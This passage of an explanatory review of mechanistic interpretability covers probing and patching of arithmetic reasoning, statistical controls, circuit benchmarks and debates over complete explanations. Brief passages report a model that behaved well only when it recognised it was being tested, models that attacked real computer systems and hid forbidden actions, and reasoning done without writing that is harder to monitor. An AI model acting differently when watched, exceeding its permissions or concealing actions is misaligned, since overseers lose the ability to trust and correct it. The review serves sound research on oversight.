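| A = 1+B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1+B, B = 2+C, C = 1+2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| A = 1+B, B = 2+C, C = 1+2 | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A = 1+B, B = 2+C, C = 1+2 | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| A = 1+B, B = 2+3, C = 4+5 | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

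In the three-step problem, C, B and A became readable in that order, each in the equation where the model wrote its value. Accuracy rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on a two-step problem.

Before the model starts writing, the value of C, the unneeded variable in the last row, is about as easy to read as that of B (43.7% against 47.7%), although only B matters for the answer. While the model writes, B becomes perfectly readable and C becomes less readable. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids working out unneeded values.

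Probes alone can't establish the timing, because a linear probe can do some of the adding itself and can also miss values that are present. So the researchers also patched activations from one problem into another. Once the model had written its steps, patching the activations at those steps could change the final answer, but patching those at the original problem could not. Each step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended mostly on the last few. This is much better evidence that the models had not settled on an answer first and then written steps to justify it.

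Kudo and colleagues' results support the claim that the final answer depends on the written steps, which is narrower than their conclusion that the steps faithfully reflect the model's internal computation. By the time the model has written "A = 1+5, A =", it only has to add two digits already in the text, so it has little need for other information. The experiments also don't show how the model adds them, and a model's written account of its addition can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was. The researchers deliberately leave open whether the model's state before writing determines which steps it writes.

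When Llama 3.2-3B gave a wrong answer, the probes could often recover the correct value from an earlier point in the solution. It is unclear why the model lost the value, but probe readings like these could help researchers find the step where a longer solution goes wrong.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model that works out its answer while it writes may also be able to work it out without writing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, evaluated (4+17)×2+7 with no written steps. The more reasoning a model can do this way, the more of it can be missing from the model's text.

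In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 "much more capable than previous Claude models" at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as one reason his team changed its research priorities. He also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it is harder to catch problems by reading it.

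These reports are consistent with the findings of Kudo and colleagues, who studied much smaller models and prompted them to write every step. A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still rely on them when it does write them. Testing this would require repeating the patching experiment on a model like Mythos 5.2, using problems it can solve both ways. If patching the written steps no longer changed the answer, the text would be a poor guide to how the model reached it.

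Researchers have to read the activations directly to find steps that a model doesn't write out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, the method that showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original lens averages over many token positions with equal weight, including some that add mostly noise. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a lens to each cluster and then combines the lenses using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad ones. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present this as an early result.

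It is unclear how much a lens limited to single-token concepts would help with olympiad problems. In the triangle with AB = 10, the exact value of CB′ is 180/7, which normally takes several tokens to write. A model may also represent the step from CX to CB′ in a form that has no name.

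## Standards an explanation should meet

Researchers use the word "mechanism" for findings of very different strength. One paper shows that a probe can read a sum, another that a few neurons matter for addition, and a third that a network follows a whole method step by step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates such claims by comparing interpretability with neuroscience, which has faced the same problem for decades.

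### From a readable number to an algorithm

Applied to the expression (2+3)×4, their distinctions give five claims, each of which needs evidence that the others don't supply:

| Claim | For (2+3)×4 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity is present | The activations contain the sum 5 | A probe reads the sum better than it could from the inputs alone |
| The model uses it | The answer depends on that 5 | Changing the 5 to 7 changes the answer to 28 |
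| A component plays a stated role | Certain neurons add the 2 and the 3 | Their output changes with either number, is the same for 1+4, and doesn't depend on the multiplier |
| The parts form the stated algorithm | Later neurons multiply this sum by 4 | Interventions on the links between the parts have the predicted effect at every later step |
| The account holds more widely | The model treats (17+26)×3 the same way, and so do other models | The same tests succeed on new kinds of input, new training runs and new models |

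Showing that a component matters is much easier than showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing when one brain region is briefly silenced but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing stopped the song by disturbing other regions further along. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components often make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of removing the component and of how later components respond. To show what a component does, a researcher has to name its operation in advance and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

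We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, neurons on both sides of the brain show the same preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not. This showed that the two sides back each other up, which experiments on one side alone could not have revealed.

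*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how such a backup misleads a search for circuits. Take a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally small. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does separate them:

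| Explanation | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the researcher knew which units to set. In a large network, different backups may operate on different inputs, and finding interventions that expose them is an unsolved problem.

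*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether explanations of a network's parts combine to explain the whole. Each part's description must be detailed enough to reproduce what that part computes, within a chosen tolerance. "These neurons handle the tens digit" fails this test because nobody could reproduce the neurons' computation from it. Exact descriptions of all the parts would together reproduce the whole network, but approximate ones might not, because small errors can accumulate, as they did in the compact proofs.

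Researchers who claim that an explanation holds more widely should also state whether they mean the algorithm or the specific components that carry it out. Researchers don't generally expect a particular neuron to do the same job in a second training run. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant through training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Failing to find the same neurons again is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm, and a researcher who makes a claim only about the algorithm should test for the algorithm.

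### Choosing between explanations that fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the dispute in which two teams gave incompatible explanations of permutation networks. They first require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could fail. They then draw on the philosophy of science for a list of qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important, in their view, are simplicity, success on data nobody had when the explanation was devised, and being hard to vary.

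An explanation is hard to vary if every small change makes it worse. More precisely, it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity, such as the number of bits it takes to write down. Suppose an explanation of how a model adds two numbers from 0 to 99 gives the right answer a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the 198 remaining sums. If the model answers 36+59 with 85, the explanation needs about 14 bits to encode this error. Adding an exception for 36+59 would remove those 14 bits but add about 21, because the exception has to specify one of 10,000 pairs and one of 198 wrong answers. A general rule about errors of ten might add 100 bits but correctly predict 50 errors, which would remove about 700.

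This gives a way to judge a "bag of heuristics". A list of neuron rules may score well if it predicts new failures, but it will score badly if it grows with each one. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability researchers have no agreed measure. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes into account many of the qualities on their list, including accuracy and simplicity.

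They also value explanations that account for several behaviours with the same parts, and find that circuit research rarely looks for them. Research on the 28 neurons that Llama 3.1-8B uses for both sums and calendar questions is an exception. If the researchers had studied only months, it would have seemed reasonable to conclude that the model has a separate circuit for them.

### Controls against false findings

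In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the usual analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose a researcher looks for a carry in a model with 32 layers, at 20 token positions, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That is 640 tests. Even if the carry is nowhere in the model, the researcher should expect

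640 × 0.05 = 32

false positives. They may not look random, either. Each layer adds to the residual stream of the one before, so a chance result at layer 14 will often recur at layers 15 and 16, and the map of results will show a convincing patch in the middle of the network.

One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.008%. Another is to pick the best place using half the data and test only that place on the other half.

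A third remedy uses untrained networks. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. To account for the search, the researcher should compare the best score anywhere in the trained network with the best score anywhere in each copy. This replaces 640 tests with one. Testing every place separately at the stricter threshold would take almost 12,800 random copies.

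Even in a single test, a probe on an untrained network can find real information, because random layers still pass on information about the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments comparing trained layers with random ones. At every layer of BERT, an early language model, probes identified whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but they did not significantly outperform probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. In the small model Pythia-160m, a probe could predict the location of a named place from the token embeddings alone, with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of these embeddings lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

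These results mean that much of what the probe recovered was already available from the words, though BERT may still have information about sentiment. The figure to report is therefore the gain over the untrained network. For the quotients in the digit-extraction networks, that gain was only about 0.02.

Other controls answer other questions:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Did training produce this result? |
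| Random weights in one block of layers | Does it depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe fit any labels at all? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Is the result specific to individual neurons? |
| A checkpoint from earlier in training | Did the structure appear together with the ability? |

Rotating the activations is a good control for a claim about single neurons but useless for a claim about directions, because a linear probe can rotate its weights to match and work equally well.

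An untrained network is also a weak baseline, since few people suspect that a model that adds correctly is computing at random. A better comparison is with a different algorithm that would give the same answers. In the permutation case, comparison with trained networks that could not use cosets, rather than with networks with random weights, revealed that the tests for cosets were weak.

Finally, a score needs a margin of error. If 93 of 100 patches give the predicted answer, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 93%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also starts from random directions, so a second search may find different ones. Patching results can change with how the researcher alters the prompt and measures the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on resampled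 data, which takes little compute because the stored activations can be reused. If different samples lead to different circuits that fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them. More data will narrow a margin of error, but it won't help researchers decide between explanations that make the same predictions in every test, as with the XOR networks.

The same work exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, provided that the paper presents them as hypotheses.

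### Testing the methods on known answers

Nobody knows the true algorithm inside a trained language model, so researchers can't check directly whether a method has found it. They therefore also build networks whose algorithms they know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Every part of the resulting network has a known function, but its weights look little like those that training produces.

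*InterpBench* (2024) uses Tracr's networks as blueprints. It trains a second transformer so that patching one of its attention heads or MLPs has the same effect as patching the matching part of the blueprint. The resulting network has trained weights and a known circuit. The collection contains 85 such networks, plus one with a simplified version of a circuit researchers proposed for GPT-2 small.

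For ordinary models, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared benchmark with two tracks. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding the quantities a model computes. The tasks include two-digit addition and subtraction. To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a donor prompt and calculates

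faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the donor's answer. Suppose m is 6 for the whole model, −6 when donor activations replace all of the model's own, and 3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (3 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)) = 9/12, or 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and measures how far the results lie from 1 overall, so a perfect method scores 0.

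*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark. The methods below all use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching connections one by one.

| Method | Planted circuits (higher is better) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B (distance) | Hard science questions, same model (distance) |
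|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradients, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Gradients, donor activations as replacements | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Gradients averaged between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The existing methods were already almost perfect on arithmetic, so the competitors had little to improve. On other tasks, they made progress by combining several methods or by discarding connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others.

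The two kinds of test rank the methods differently. Averaging gradients between two inputs gives a near-perfect result on arithmetic but the lowest of the four scores on planted circuits. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the two-unit example above, in which a circuit could reproduce the output perfectly and leave out half of what the network does.

A distance near zero also doesn't show which algorithm the circuit uses, because its MLPs could either rotate circles or apply a bag of heuristics. A second measure in the benchmark is an even weaker test of an explanation, because it rewards any circuit that favours the right answer. On the task of naming a recipient, one method scored 3.20 on this measure in Gemma 2, where a score of 1 would match the model. Its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did, probably because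 they left out parts of the model that work against that answer.

On the other track, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that describe activations as combinations of a few active features, did no better than the model's own neurons. In the competition, one team raised the scores considerably with non-linear mappings. Those gains are hard to interpret because a flexible mapping may itself have computed the quantity.

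Planted circuits come from short programs that people wrote, with each step implemented by a whole attention head or MLP. A language model may spread one step over many components, or have no single algorithm to find. So failure on planted circuits is a good reason to distrust a method, but success is much weaker evidence that the method will work on Llama.

### How complete an explanation has to be

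No one has met the full standard for a large language model on anything as complex as an olympiad problem, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists pursuing complete explanations and pursuing useful ones as two of six orientations within the field.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models, citing several obstacles. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap (superposition). The substitute networks that researchers train to untangle these concepts leave errors that show no sign of going away. Self-repair obscures the results of interventions. Models also now work through long texts, use tools and act over many turns, which makes their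 algorithms far more complicated.

The team proposes judging research by its results on measurable tasks. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They got this result with only a very partial understanding of the model, using a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. It learned more from testing whether probes built on the autoencoders' features worked better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

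Google DeepMind accepts predictions about a mechanism as a suitable task, and it doesn't call complete explanations useless. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

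Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by taking them apart into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, alongside studies of model cognition at other levels of description. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

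Goodfire has argued the opposite. In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. He retrained InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

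He also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. With each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately, about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He thinks many neurons only seem to mix unrelated things, because each new thing they detect builds on an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

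Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other findings are consistent with it. Mueller and colleagues saw no advantage for autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which let them trace circuits directly through the neurons. If that works widely, researchers can avoid the substitute networks and their errors.

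This would remove one of Google DeepMind's obstacles, but self-repair and long chains of thought would remain. It also concerns what single neurons respond to, which is not yet a description of an algorithm. Researchers matched most of a model's important arithmetic neurons to simple rules but still couldn't explain the model's mistakes well.

How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose. To find out whether a model relied on a step it didn't write down, researchers only need to show that the model represented the step's result and that its answer depended on that result. Predicting how a model will handle a sum unlike any it has been tested on requires knowing how the parts of its computation fit together. Even explanations with practical aims need controls. Intervening along a direction that appears to reveal hidden misbehaviour may simply have damaged the model, and only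 a comparison with interventions of the same size along other directions can show whether it did.

### Reading a paper that claims to have found an algorithm

1. Does the headline claim match the experiments? Look for a paper that says a model "computes" a quantity when it tested only whether a probe could read it.
2. Which other algorithms would give the same answers? At least one experiment should have a different predicted result for each of them.
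3. Did the researchers search as hard for the rival's intermediate quantities as for their own?
4. How well does the same analysis work on an untrained network, or on a bare list of the inputs?
5. How many layers, positions, components and settings did they try, and did they test their final choice on new data?
6. Could the donor activation have carried the original inputs or the finished answer along with the intermediate quantity?
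7. Could the mapping between algorithm and network have done the calculation itself?
8. Which inputs did they leave out? An account based only on problems the model solved may not explain the ones it got wrong.
9. How much do the results change with different prompts, a second search or another way of measuring the effect?
10. Did they test other kinds of input, training runs and models, and at what level did the account still hold?
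11. Did the account predict something nobody had seen, such as a particular error or a repair that worked?
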